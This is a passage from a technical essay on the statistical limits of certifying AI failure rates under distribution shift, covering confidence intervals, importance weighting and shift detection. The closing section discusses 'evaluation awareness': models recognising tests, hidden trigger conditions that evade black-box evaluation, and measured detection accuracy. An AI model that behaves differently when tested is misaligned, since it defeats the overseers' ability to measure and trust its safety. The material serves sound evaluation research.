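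The ordinary certificate uses only the labels and equals their failure rate plus 1.645 standard errors. It reaches exactly this minimum for every δ at once. No honest method without a shift cap can produce lower figures more often, no matter how large the evaluation is.

### Combining a small trial with a large database

Chen and colleagues prove that an estimate can adapt to an unknown shift but an interval cannot, in a setting with a small randomised trial and a large database of patient records. The trial corresponds to the deployment labels, and the records correspond to the evaluation data.

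For estimation, soft thresholding was tested in simulations with about 250 trial patients and 10,000 records. In one set of simulations, the estimate from the trial alone had 29 times the oracle's squared error when the records were unbiased, and the estimate from the records alone had 21 times the oracle's squared error when the bias was very large. The squared error of soft thresholding always stayed below five times the oracle's.

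An oracle can also use the cap to build a confidence interval. It chooses between the trial and the pooled data by the same rule it uses for estimates, and extends the pooled interval by the cap at each end.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 evaluation prompts and 400 deployment labels, and the failure rate is about 2%. The pooled standard error is 0.044 percentage points, so the pooled interval extends 1.96 × 0.044 ≈ 0.09 points on either side before the developer adds the cap. With the deployment labels alone, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the interval extends 1.96 × 0.7 ≈ 1.37 points on either side.

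| Cap on the bias (percentage points) | Half-width after pooling | Half-width from labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 1.37 |

With a cap of 0.05 points (0.0005 as a proportion), the developer can publish 2% ± 0.14 points instead of 2% ± 1.37. That is a tenfold improvement, and it comes from knowing the cap. (Pooling stays better until the cap reaches about 1.3 points. The oracle of Chen and colleagues switches to labels at 0.7, which costs less than a factor of two.)

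Now suppose the bias really is at most 0.05 points, but the developer can rule out only a bias of more than 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected length of an honest interval is then at least of order

pooled standard error + min(standard error of the labels, cap)

where the cap is the 0.5 points that the developer has to allow for. The actual bias does not appear in the formula. An interval that has to be valid for a bias of 0.5 points can't be of a smaller order when the bias is 0.05 points, or even zero.

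The proof uses two worlds again. For a two-sided interval in world A, the probability of containing A's value is at least 1 − α, and the probability of containing B's value is at least 1 − α − TV. The interval therefore contains both values with probability at least 1 − 2α − TV, and whenever it does, it is at least as long as the gap between them. This gives

expected length in A ≥ gap × (1 − 2α − TV)

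Bias in the records can hide the difference between the worlds. In one of Chen and colleagues' pairs, the true effect is zero in world A and equal to the cap in world B, but the records show zero in both. Only the trial data can distinguish the two worlds, and they can't do so reliably if the gap between the true effects is no more than the trial's standard error.

The penalty for not knowing the shift is therefore much larger for certificates than the logarithmic penalty for estimates. In the worst case, an honest interval is longer than the oracle's by a factor of about the square root of the ratio of evaluation prompts to labels. With 100,000 prompts and 400 labels, that factor is √250 ≈ 16, the ratio of 1.37 to 0.09. Collecting more evaluation prompts increases it, because only the oracle can use them.

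The developer loses nothing in two cases. If the cap is smaller than the pooled standard error, the developer can pool the data and widen the interval slightly. If the cap is larger than the standard error of the labels, even an oracle would gain little from the evaluation data. In other cases, Chen and colleagues advise using the trial alone, unless the researcher has strong reason to believe the bias is much smaller than the trial's standard error.

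A developer could still design an honest two-sided interval to be as short as possible when there is no shift. With normal errors, this reduces the expected length by at most about 15%. As shown above, the same approach does not tighten an upper bound.

One of the paper's real examples is LEADER, a diabetes drug trial with 9,340 patients. The drug reduced the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 1.83 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.72. In insurance records for 168,692 patients, the reduction was 0.71 points, with a standard error of 0.07. Soft thresholding gives an estimate of 0.75. A researcher who knew that the records were unbiased could pool the two sources and report 0.72 ± 0.14. Without that knowledge, the researcher can still report the estimate of 0.75, but the valid interval is the one from the trial, 1.83 ± 1.41. The two sources differ by about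 1.5 standard errors, which is too little to show whether the records are biased.

*Introducing the b-value* (2026) offers a way to publish results when nobody knows the cap on the bias. It constructs a sequence of confidence intervals, each valid under a different assumed cap, measured in standard errors of the unbiased estimate. The table above is a simple example. Readers can choose the row they find credible, and a sceptic can see how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. This makes the assumption visible, but someone still has to choose a row to get a single certificate.

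### What a prior over shifts buys

The two-world argument requires a certificate to hold in every world in the class, including very unlikely ones. A developer who thinks large hidden shifts are unlikely could reasonably object that they should be able to use that belief.

This objection has some force in curve estimation, because the curves that make adaptation impossible are rare under some priors. Bull considers priors that choose the size of a curve's fluctuations at random at every scale, as do Hoffmann and Nickl. Under Bull's prior, the probability of drawing a curve that violates self-similarity for every ε is zero. Hoffmann and Nickl show that the curves they have to exclude at each sample size have a vanishing probability.

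Suppose a developer believes there is a 90% chance of world A, where the model never fails, and a 10% chance of world B, where it fails on 0.5% of outputs in deployment but never in the evaluation. The evaluation will show no failures in either world, so by Bayes's rule the probability of world B remains 10% however many prompts the developer tests. A bound that is right with 95% probability under this belief must be at least 0.5%, and it comes entirely from the prior.

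With 300 clean deployment labels, the calculation changes. Labels this clean occur 22% of the time in world B, so its probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.22) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.22) ≈ 2.4%

The prior lets the developer publish a bound of zero with more than 95% confidence, an improvement on the bound of about 1% that an honest certificate would give from the same labels. But in world B the bound of zero is false, and the developer will publish it 22% of the time, more than four times the 5% error rate that an honest certificate allows.

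The bound also depends on an accurate prior. If half of all releases were like world B instead of a tenth, the method would be wrong in 11% of releases instead of 2.2%. A prior could come from a record of earlier releases if the new one resembles them. The difference between test prompts and real use depends on what users want and how evaluators write tests, and it has no obvious equivalent to the random fluctuations in Bull's prior. If a model behaves differently when it is tested, the two worlds may not even require an unlikely coincidence.

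Bayesian methods also have a coverage problem. For models with a few parameters, a region with 95% posterior probability usually has close to 95% coverage when there are enough data. Nickl cites a 1999 result by the statistician Freedman showing that this can fail when the unknown is a whole curve, even if the evaluator knows how smooth the curve is. Enlarging the region by some factor can restore coverage, but Nickl objects that in practice nobody knows which factor to use.

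### Coverage on average

In the example with the prior, the certificate is wrong in only 2.2% of releases, because most releases are like world A. An insurer that covers hundreds of models could accept a method that is wrong 22% of the time for a few of them if it is almost never wrong for the rest. The average is less useful to a regulator deciding about one model, because the errors are concentrated in the releases where deployment is more dangerous than the evaluation.

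Statisticians also use a weaker kind of coverage, in which the limit on errors holds for each fixed world once the sample is large enough, but the sample size needed can differ from world to world. Hoffmann and Nickl call confidence bands with only this property "dishonest" and show that they can adapt fully, so Low's impossibility result does not apply to them.

A developer could test whether the deployment labels differ significantly from the evaluation and, if they don't, publish the short interval from the pooled data. This method does not guarantee 95% coverage. Suppose the risk is 2% in an evaluation of 100,000 prompts and 3% in deployment, where the developer has 400 labels. A test at the 5% level misses the difference about two-thirds of the time, and each time the developer publishes an interval of about 2% ± 0.09 percentage points, far from the true 3%. Coverage is therefore at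 most about one-third.

With a hundred times as much data of both kinds, the test would almost always detect a difference of one point. But it would miss a difference of 0.1 points about 70% of the time, and the pooled interval, now ten times shorter, would again exclude the truth. Enough data solve the problem for any given shift, but no fixed amount of data solves it for every shift, because there is always one that the test usually misses and the interval does not cover. Hoffmann and Nickl warn against relying on results that hold only with enough data when the sample size is fixed, because the sample size at which coverage begins depends on the unknown curve.

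Hoffmann and Nickl prefer to state openly which cases the evaluator excludes. In their theory, honest bands can adapt if the evaluator keeps the smooth curves and removes the rough ones that are too close to them for a test to distinguish. They also prove that the gap must be at least of the order that a test can detect. With the 400 labels, this would mean assuming that the deployment risk is either 2% or at least about 5%, since a test using the labels can distinguish those two rates with a 5% chance of error in each direction. Hoffmann and Nickl argue that it may be sensible to exclude curves whose smoothness no test could identify, because smoothness classes are themselves a modelling choice. That defence is weaker for deployment risk, because a rate of 3% is no more unusual than one of 5%, and the only reason to exclude it would be that a test using the labels cannot reliably distinguish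 it from 2%.

### What self-similarity would mean for shifts

A self-similarity condition for shifts would let the developer infer an unobserved difference from an observed one. Suppose reviewers may read only the conversations of users who have agreed to it. These users are not a random sample, but the developer can measure how far their failure rate is from the evaluation's. The condition would then be that this measured gap is at least ε times the gap for everyone else, so that

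unmeasured gap ≤ measured gap / ε

If the measured gap is 0.05 percentage points, then ε = 0.5 gives a cap of 0.1 points on the gap for the remaining users, ε = 0.1 gives 0.5 points, and ε = 0.01 gives 5 points.

Such a condition rules out world B directly, because a large change can no longer occur while the measurement stays the same. This is plausible for some kinds of shift. If a new release attracts more medical questions, their number will probably rise among both groups of users. But the condition is implausibly strong when the measured gap is zero, because it then implies no gap for anyone else, whatever the value of ε. If the model fails only in Welsh and none of the users who agreed to a review write in Welsh, the measured gap may well be zero.

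The developer would also have to choose ε. *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (Armstrong, 2020) proves that no method could learn ε from the data. A confidence band that has to be valid for all curves with a given ε is wider by a factor of order ε^(−1/(2β+1)), even if the true curve is much more self-similar than ε requires. For β = 1, reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 makes the band about 4.6 times as wide.

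A small ε would be a bigger problem for shifts than for curve estimation. An evaluator estimating a curve can respond to a small ε by averaging over a narrower window, which reduces the possible bias but adds noise. A developer has no similar way to bring the evaluation closer to the unmeasured users, so reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 makes the cap 100 times as large.

Bull suggests that evaluators could set the constants from knowledge of their field, or by convention, as they do with the 95% confidence level. The comparison is not quite right, because a confidence level sets how often the developer is willing to be wrong, while ε is a claim about users and models, and it may be false. Armstrong's result means the data can't correct a bad choice of ε. A developer who picks ε is still choosing a shift cap, expressed as a multiple of the measured gap instead of in percentage points.

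## Can the size of the shift be measured from unlabelled deployment inputs?

Unlabelled deployment inputs show which requests occur and how often, but not how often the model fails on them. On their own, they can't rule out a conditional shift of any size, so they can't replace an assumed cap on the shift. They are easier to collect than labels, because users supply thousands of inputs once a model is in limited release, whereas each label takes a judge's time.

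### What unlabelled inputs leave open

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider a developer who knows the whole evaluation distribution, including labels, and exactly how common each input is in deployment, but not the deployment labels. They prove that even this developer can work out an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy only if what the developer knows and assumes determines how likely each label is for every deployment input.

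In the proof, two worlds, A and B, have different label probabilities but both fit everything the developer knows. A classifier that always picks the label whose probability is higher in A than in B is more accurate in A, but the developer sees the same data in both worlds. For a particular model the differences might cancel out, but the developer could not tell whether they do.

Every method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, and a different assumption can give a different answer from the same data. Suppose a filter blocks every request that mentions a weapon. In the evaluation, 10% of requests are harmful, and 80% of harmful requests mention a weapon, compared with 10% of harmless ones, so 17% of all requests mention one. In deployment, 31% do. People may now mention weapons more often, with a request that mentions one as likely to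 be harmful as before (covariate shift). Or a larger share of requests may be harmful, with harmful and harmless requests each looking the same as before (label shift).

| Assumption | Harmful requests in deployment | Harmful requests that get through, as a share of all requests | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 16% | 1.7% | 18% |
| Label shift | 30% | 6.0% | 13% |

More than three times as many harmful requests get through under label shift, and unlabelled requests can't show which row is right, however many are collected. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves, in which the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier.

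*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for classifiers that may list several possible labels for an input. The list must contain the correct label with, say, 90% probability for each class separately. Suppose a classifier sorts messages by type of harm and rates "self-harm" as a poor fit for every message in Welsh. In world A, no Welsh message is about self-harm, and in world B, many are. The distribution of messages is the same in both worlds, so a method without deployment labels produces the same lists in both. To meet the 90% target in world B, it has to list "self-harm" for many Welsh messages, and all of those entries are unnecessary in world A. More unlabelled messages would give a more precise estimate of how many are in Welsh, but they would not help distinguish the two worlds.

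A method that lists every label for every input is always valid but uninformative, like a certificate of 100%. The developer needs deployment labels to do better without an assumption about the shift. With ten classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' method needs at least 57 labels from a class before it can leave that class off any list.

Estimates can still be accurate in practice. Garg and colleagues propose estimating the error rate from the model's confidence. If a model is wrong on 8% of evaluation inputs, the developer finds the confidence level that 8% of all evaluation inputs fall below. If 12% of deployment inputs fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 12%. Across a range of image and text data sets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail for some shifts, and it provides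 no bound on its error. After an evaluation with no failures, it counts only deployment inputs on which the model is less confident than on any evaluation input, so the estimate stays at zero if the model gives harmful answers confidently.

### Assumptions that restore identification

Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs is unknown, and it can be measured from unlabelled deployment inputs. Every deployment input must also be one that the evaluation could have produced. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) relaxes the usual definition and requires only that the average outcome for each input stay the same. When the loss is always 0 or 1, this requirement is no weaker than the usual one, because the average loss for an input determines the whole distribution of its loss.

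Under label shift, the developer can work out the new label shares from the unlabelled inputs. In the filter example, if π is the share of harmful requests in deployment, then 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.31, so π is 30%. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) does this for more general labels, using labelled data from the old distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one. A developer could also treat "failure" as the label and assume that the inputs that cause failures have become more common but otherwise look the same. This doesn't work after 3,000 prompts without a failure, because the developer has no example of an input that causes one.

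Capping the joint density ratio at B limits the failure rate to B times the evaluation risk but does not determine the exact rate. This bound does not use unlabelled inputs.

Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. If 85% of deployment requests mentioned a weapon, no mix of the old harmful and harmless requests could explain it, because only 80% of the harmful ones mention a weapon, and the harmless ones do so less often. But unlabelled inputs can never rule out covariate shift if they could all have occurred in the evaluation, because the mix of inputs can change while the failure rate on each input stays the same. A developer who assumes covariate shift has to justify that assumption in some other way.

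### Importance weighting

Weighting test outcomes by their density ratios w, as before, is known as importance weighting:

estimated R_Q = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ)Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is 1 if the model failed on prompt i and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average, but a failure with a weight of 10 counts ten times, so a few prompts can dominate the result. Its variance is

(average under P of w²F − R_Q²) / n

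If w never exceeds B, the average of w²F is at most B · R_Q. When failures are rare, n test prompts then give at least about as much information as n/B deployment labels.

In the earlier medical chatbot example, medical questions had a weight of 10 and all other prompts had a weight of 0.82. A test of 3,000 prompts contains about 60 medical questions. The weighted estimate of the deployment failure rate is 0.14%, with a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Labelling about 400 deployment inputs would give an equally precise estimate. A common rule of thumb, the effective sample size n/(1 + χ²), gives 1,130, which is too high here because the model fails mostly on the questions with the largest weights.

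Certificates weaken in the same way. If all 3,000 prompts are clean, the 60 medical ones show only that the failure rate on medical questions is below 4.9%. Those questions make up 20% of use, so even though the developer knows the weights exactly, the certificate is about 1.0%, compared with 0.1% without a shift. Including 600 medical questions among the 3,000 prompts would bring it back to about 0.1%.

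Weighting can't help with inputs that the evaluation never produces, such as the Welsh requests. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) points out that old data help predict the outcome at a new input only if some of the data lie close to it. If 1% of requests are in Welsh and the test had none, a valid certificate has to add the full 1% to its risk bound, in case the model fails on all of them. The developer can measure that 1% from unlabelled requests if somebody thinks to check their language.

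A stronger assumption can sometimes let a developer apply evaluation results to deployment inputs that differ from those in the evaluation. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) assumes that the old and new inputs look alike once they are described by the right features. Say the developer of a filter knows that either topic or tone determines whether a request is harmful, but not which. If harmful and harmless evaluation requests have the same tone, the evaluation data are enough to show that topic determines harm. If both features predict harm perfectly in the evaluation, unlabelled deployment requests may still show which one matters. For example, if their topics are familiar but their tones are not, the assumption rules out tone. But if deployment combines familiar topics and tones in new ways, so that the two features give opposite predictions, the developer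 needs labels, though probably only a few. Judged by density ratios, learning from the evaluation would seem hopeless in such cases, because the deployment inputs may never have occurred before.

In practice, the developer also has to estimate the weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes that the density ratio either has a cap or is known exactly. *Available Guardrails* shows the drawbacks estimated weights can have, using CLINC, a benchmark in which a system sorts user requests by intent. Out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test set, which stands in for deployment, so they have a density ratio of 2.9 and the other requests have a ratio of 0.87.

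The paper treats this as label shift and also tests larger changes. When 30% of requests were out of scope, the precision of a system calibrated on the old mix fell to 0.753, below the target of 0.90. Reweighting with the exact ratios raised precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated ratios, it answered 68.7%, but precision was 0.867, still below the target.

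### How much data a certificate needs

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao et al., 2026) works out how much data it takes to certify a system that may decline to answer. An operator wants to promise that the system will answer at least a share β of deployment requests and that at most a share α of its answers will be wrong. The operator has n labelled evaluation examples and m unlabelled deployment inputs, and assumes covariate shift with a capped density ratio. The method must either certify a rule for when the system answers or refuse to certify one.

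The cost depends on how much room the operator has. Let s be the gap between β and the largest share of requests that the system could answer within the error limit. Let κ be how far the failure rate on borderline requests exceeds α. Leaving out constants and logarithms, certification needs

n ≈ β/(κs)² and m ≈ β/s²

For example, suppose the error limit is 20%, the system could answer 55% of requests within that limit, the promised answer rate is 50%, and the failure rate on borderline requests is 25%. The formulas then give 80,000 labelled examples but only 200 unlabelled inputs. The labelled examples have to establish the error rate, while the unlabelled inputs only check how many requests the system will answer. Halving s, the gap between 55% and 50%, quadruples both numbers.

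These amounts are enough for an operator who knows every density ratio. Liu and colleagues prove that an operator who knows only a cap on the ratio may be unable to certify the system, however much data they have. Their proof divides part of the input space into a huge number of small, paired cells. In one version, the system fails on 75% of requests in one cell of each pair and on 25% in the other. One cell of each pair is 1.5 times as common in deployment as in the evaluation, and the other is half as common. In world A, the safer cell always becomes more common, and in world B, the riskier one does. The system can answer nine-sixteenths of requests in either world, but 42% of those answers are wrong in world A and 56% in world B. If the limit is 50%, the operator should certify in world A and refuse in world B.

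To tell the two worlds apart, the operator has to learn from evaluation labels which cell in a pair fails more often, and from deployment inputs which cell in the same pair has gained traffic. If there are far more pairs than observations, hardly any pair appears in both samples, and the two worlds produce almost the same data. This can happen at any sample size if the cells are small enough. Free text may be close to this case, because most prompts longer than a few words occur only once. An operator who knew both distributions perfectly could still calculate the failure rate, so assuming covariate shift is enough to identify the rate but not to certify it from a finite sample.

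The problem becomes solvable if the operator divides the inputs into a fixed number of groups in advance, such as topics, and assumes that the density ratio is constant within each group. However, estimating the weights can require many more examples. In one simulation, a method with exact weights always certified with 16,384 examples, while a method with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The methods also differ in other ways, so this ratio overstates how many extra examples are needed for estimating the weights alone. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method with exact weights certified in 583 and the method with estimated weights in only 8, and neither issued a false certificate. A plug-in method, which treats estimates as if they were exact, certified in all 1,024 settings but was wrong significantly more often than allowed in 662 of them.

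Liu and colleagues also found that the effective sample size can be a poor guide to how many examples are needed. Its rank correlation with that number was 0.03 across 640 simulated settings. A similar measure that included only the requests the system would answer had a correlation of 0.94.

The grouping remains an assumption. If traffic within a topic shifts towards the questions the system gets wrong, the certificate can be false, and no one can measure the resulting error from unlabelled inputs. Liu and colleagues constructed such a case, and their method issued false certificates without warning.

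They also tried the method on real questions. The labelled data came from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and the deployment questions from NewsQA, a similar set about news articles. The operator wanted at least 60% of questions answered with at most 10% of answers wrong. The method refused to certify the model in all 2,000 runs, half with Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they later checked the NewsQA labels, they estimated that the two models could answer only 5% and 21% of questions within the error limit, so refusing was right. The plug-in method certified Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of runs, although about 28% of its answers were wrong.

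### Detecting a shift and bounding it

A developer who doesn't want to estimate density ratios could try to measure the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs and add it to the evaluation bound. Showing that this distance is large is fairly easy. The developer mixes evaluation and deployment inputs, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and checks it on inputs that it has not seen. Let A be the event that the classifier says "deployment". Its balanced accuracy a is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of input:

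a = ½ · [Q(A) + 1 − P(A)], so Q(A) − P(A) = 2a − 1

Total variation is the largest such difference over all events, so it is at least 2a − 1. In the CLINC example, a classifier that labels exactly the out-of-scope requests as "deployment" is correct on 18.18% of deployment inputs and 93.75% of evaluation inputs. Its balanced accuracy is 56%, barely better than guessing, but this still shows that the total variation distance is at least 0.12.

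A certificate needs an upper limit on the distance, but a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit. If the classifier does no better than guessing, its balanced accuracy is 50% and the lower limit is zero. A better classifier might still detect that the deployment inputs include more questions about toddlers, or a rare string that triggers failures. The best possible classifier would give the exact distance, but the developer cannot confirm that a given classifier is the best possible.

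Sampling error is another obstacle when failures are rare. Even for a single event that covers about half of the inputs, measuring the difference between Q(A) and P(A) to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about two million inputs from each distribution. A developer who bounds the shift this way can't certify a failure rate near 0.1% with a smaller sample.

The same gap between detecting and measuring a shift appears in theory, where inputs fall into k categories. Suppose a million categories were equally common in the evaluation, and the developer wants to know whether half of them have disappeared in deployment. The developer can count the pairs of deployment inputs that share a category. Among 5,000 inputs, there will be about 12 such pairs if nothing has changed and about 25 if half of the categories are gone. This difference is detectable even though the sample contains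 only a tiny fraction of the categories. In general, the number of inputs such a test needs grows with the square root of k. *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions* (2019) studies how the number needed to compare two samples depends on the distribution they come from.

Estimating the distance itself is much harder. Comparing how often each category appears in the two samples can greatly overestimate it. Two samples of 10,000 inputs from the same million equally common categories will have only about 100 categories in common, so this comparison gives a distance of about 0.99 when the true distance is zero. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) gives the best possible method for estimating the L₁ distance, which is twice the total variation distance. With n samples, it is about as accurate as the simple comparison is with n ln n.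 For k categories, this reduces the number of samples needed for a given accuracy from order k to order k/log k. For a million categories, that is about 72,000, multiplied by a factor that grows as the developer demands more accuracy.

For free text, k is extremely large. Even ten-word prompts from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take 10³⁰ forms, which makes k/log k about 10²⁸. Some real prompts are much more common than others, which helps, but the developer would have to know how uneven the frequencies are to rely on this.

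Grouping prompts into 1,000 topics makes the number manageable but hides any change within a topic. If the only change is that medical questions are now about toddlers instead of adults, the distance between the topic distributions is zero. Grouping never increases the total variation distance, so even a perfect measurement of the distance between topic distributions is another lower limit on the distance between prompt distributions.

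Comparing inputs cannot detect a conditional shift. Even a monitor that uses labels may be slow to detect one, and the system serves the affected answers in the meantime. *Available Guardrails* tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. The test turned 2.5% of the system's confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. The monitor detected this change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

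### Estimating a cap from variation in the evaluation data

The evaluation data themselves may hint at how much things could change. Cauchois and colleagues, who showed how to adjust conformal prediction for a known radius, also suggest a way to choose the radius. They reason that future data could differ from the current data at least as much as parts of the current data differ from the whole. Their method looks for the parts on which the system does worst:

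1. Represent each input as a list of numbers and choose a random direction in that space.
2. Among all slices along this direction that contain at least, say, a third of the data, find the one where the prediction sets miss the correct answer most often.
3. Repeat this for thousands of directions, and enlarge the prediction sets until they reach the target coverage on the worst slice for nearly all of them.
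4. Calculate the radius that would have led to prediction sets of this size.

A faster version uses regression to search for the direction in which the model's errors grow most, but it finds that direction only under strong assumptions.

The method has a sound basis if deployment only changes the mix of groups already in the evaluation. Prediction sets with 90% coverage in every group have at least 90% coverage in any mix of them. Turning the result into a radius extends the protection to other shifts of the same size, including conditional shifts. But the evaluation data do not show that the deployment shift will be that small, and Cauchois and colleagues call their approach heuristic. In an experiment on nine regression data sets with artificial covariate shifts, they fixed the chi-square radius at 0.01, roughly the median size of the shifts. This raised average coverage above the 95% target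 on five data sets where the standard method had fallen short, but not on every data set.

A developer could apply the same idea to failure rates. If a model fails on 2% of test prompts overall and 4% in the worst third, a chi-square radius of about 0.02 is just large enough for the earlier bound to reach 4%. But if the model has no failures on 3,000 test prompts, the failure rate is zero in every slice, so the estimated radius is also zero. The method would then make no allowance for shift, because without failures the test can't show how the failure rate varies. Shifts measured at earlier releases could also be used to estimate the radius, if the next release resembles them.

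### Accepting with a guarantee or rejecting

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid measuring the distance altogether. Their learner receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one, and either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

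- If it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε, whatever that distribution is (soundness).
- If the two input distributions are identical, it accepts (completeness).

Without completeness, the learner could satisfy soundness by always rejecting.

For example, suppose a filter gives each request a single score, and a request is harmful exactly when its score is above some threshold, which is the same in evaluation and deployment. The labelled examples show that the threshold lies between 0.70 and 0.71. If the developer sets the filter's cutoff in that range, it can misjudge only requests that score within the range. If these make up less than 1% of deployment requests, the filter's error rate is below 1%, even if the two input distributions are otherwise completely different. The developer only needs to estimate this share from unlabelled deployment requests,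 subject to sampling error, rather than the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event.

With many input variables, the range of uncertain inputs is harder to find and can be much larger. Klivans and colleagues therefore also use a test based on moments, which are averages of the input variables and of their products. The learner rejects if the low-order moments of the deployment inputs differ from those of the evaluation inputs. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. The test works for rules that lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments and is about the same in deployment if they match.

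This succeeds where a general comparison of distributions does not. Klivans and colleagues note that even in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples exponential in the number of variables. Their own methods are far more efficient for several simple kinds of rule, such as small decision trees and halfspaces, which classify inputs by whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. They also prove that no such efficient method exists for some other rules. For example, any learner of this kind needs a running time exponential in the number of variables for monotone functions, whose output never switches from yes to no when an input variable increases.

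The guarantee also depends on the labels. If no rule in the class classifies both evaluation and deployment inputs correctly, the error bound becomes a multiple of λ, the combined error from the Ben-David bound, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. The learner can therefore accept deployment inputs that perfectly match the evaluation inputs even when a conditional shift makes the classifier wrong.

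For a language model, the relevant rule would separate the prompts on which the model fails from the rest. A developer would have to know that this rule belongs to a simple class and stays the same after release. Most of these results also require evaluation inputs that follow a Gaussian or uniform distribution, which prompts written in ordinary language do not.

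## What if the model behaves differently when it is tested?

The prompts that a model fails on may share no topic or wording, only the fact that they do not come from a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". It does not require an intent to deceive. A model trained on thousands of benchmark questions could have learned to take more care with anything that looks like one.

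A model can detect that it is being tested only from its input. If two inputs are identical and the model's settings are the same, the probability of failure is the same. A difference in behaviour between test and use is therefore, strictly speaking, a covariate shift, in which deployment inputs contain some cue that test inputs lack, or the reverse. The cue may be very small. Suppose a developer tests whether a coding agent deletes a customer's database without permission, using a database with 20 rows when the real ones have millions. An evaluator who compares the requests by topic and wording will find no difference, so if the agent behaves worse with the real databases, the change will look like a conditional shift.

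Grouping prompts by topic, averaging over similar inputs and limiting the transport distance don't help here, because they all rely on similar inputs having similar failure rates. More test prompts may not help either. A developer who notices that a test contains no Welsh can add some, but any database requests they add will probably also use databases with 20 rows.

### A condition that tests rarely meet

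Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much risk such a cue can hide. Inputs meet some condition with probability ε in the evaluation and δ in deployment, and meeting it raises the model's expected loss by L. On all other inputs, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. An evaluator runs m random test prompts and estimates the deployment risk. For either the safe model or the unsafe one, the expected error of that estimate is at least

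(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

This is another two-world argument. The two models' deployment risks differ by δL, but with probability (1 − ε)^m no test prompt meets the condition and both models produce the same results. In that case, the evaluator's risk estimate is off by at least δL/2 for at least one of the models. If the two models are equally likely, the estimate is off by that much at least half the time, so the expected error is at least δL/4.

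Suppose one test prompt in 100,000 meets the condition (ε = 0.00001), one deployment prompt in 20 does (δ = 0.05), and the unsafe model fails on every prompt that meets it (L = 1). With m = 10,000 test prompts, the probability that none meets the condition is (1 − ε)^m, or about 0.905. The expected error is therefore at least 0.0125 × 0.905, or about 1.1 percentage points. The zero-failure bound from 10,000 clean prompts is 0.03%, but the unsafe model fails on 5% of deployment prompts.

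The evaluator needs ln(20)/ε prompts, or about 300,000, to meet the condition at least once with 95% probability. The condition is 5,000 times as common in deployment as in the test. With a density-ratio cap of 5,000, the evaluator could certify only that the deployment risk is at most 5%, even if all 300,000 prompts were clean. Certifying a risk of at most 0.1% would take 15 million clean prompts.

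The bound covers the worst case over models, so it does not show that any trained model has such a condition. It assumes that the model's behaviour on other inputs does not reveal the condition, and it applies only to random test prompts. For evaluators who choose their prompts, Srivastava's bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is of order ε instead of δ and is only about 0.0002 percentage points in the example. The proof makes searching useless by scattering the condition at random over all possible inputs, but this means that deployment inputs also satisfy it with average probability ε. This leaves open whether a skilled tester could find a condition that is rare in the test and common in use. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, Srivastava proves that some models have unsafe behaviour that deployment always triggers and that no evaluator with realistic computing power can find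 by querying the model.

### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize evaluations. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from evaluations. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random evaluation transcript a higher score than a random deployment transcript, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

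Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. They chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, because different questions work best on different models. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. An AUROC of A is possible only if the total variation distance between the two sets of transcripts is at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). Ignoring sampling error, an AUROC of 0.89 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.53, and a certificate based on total variation would be above 53%.

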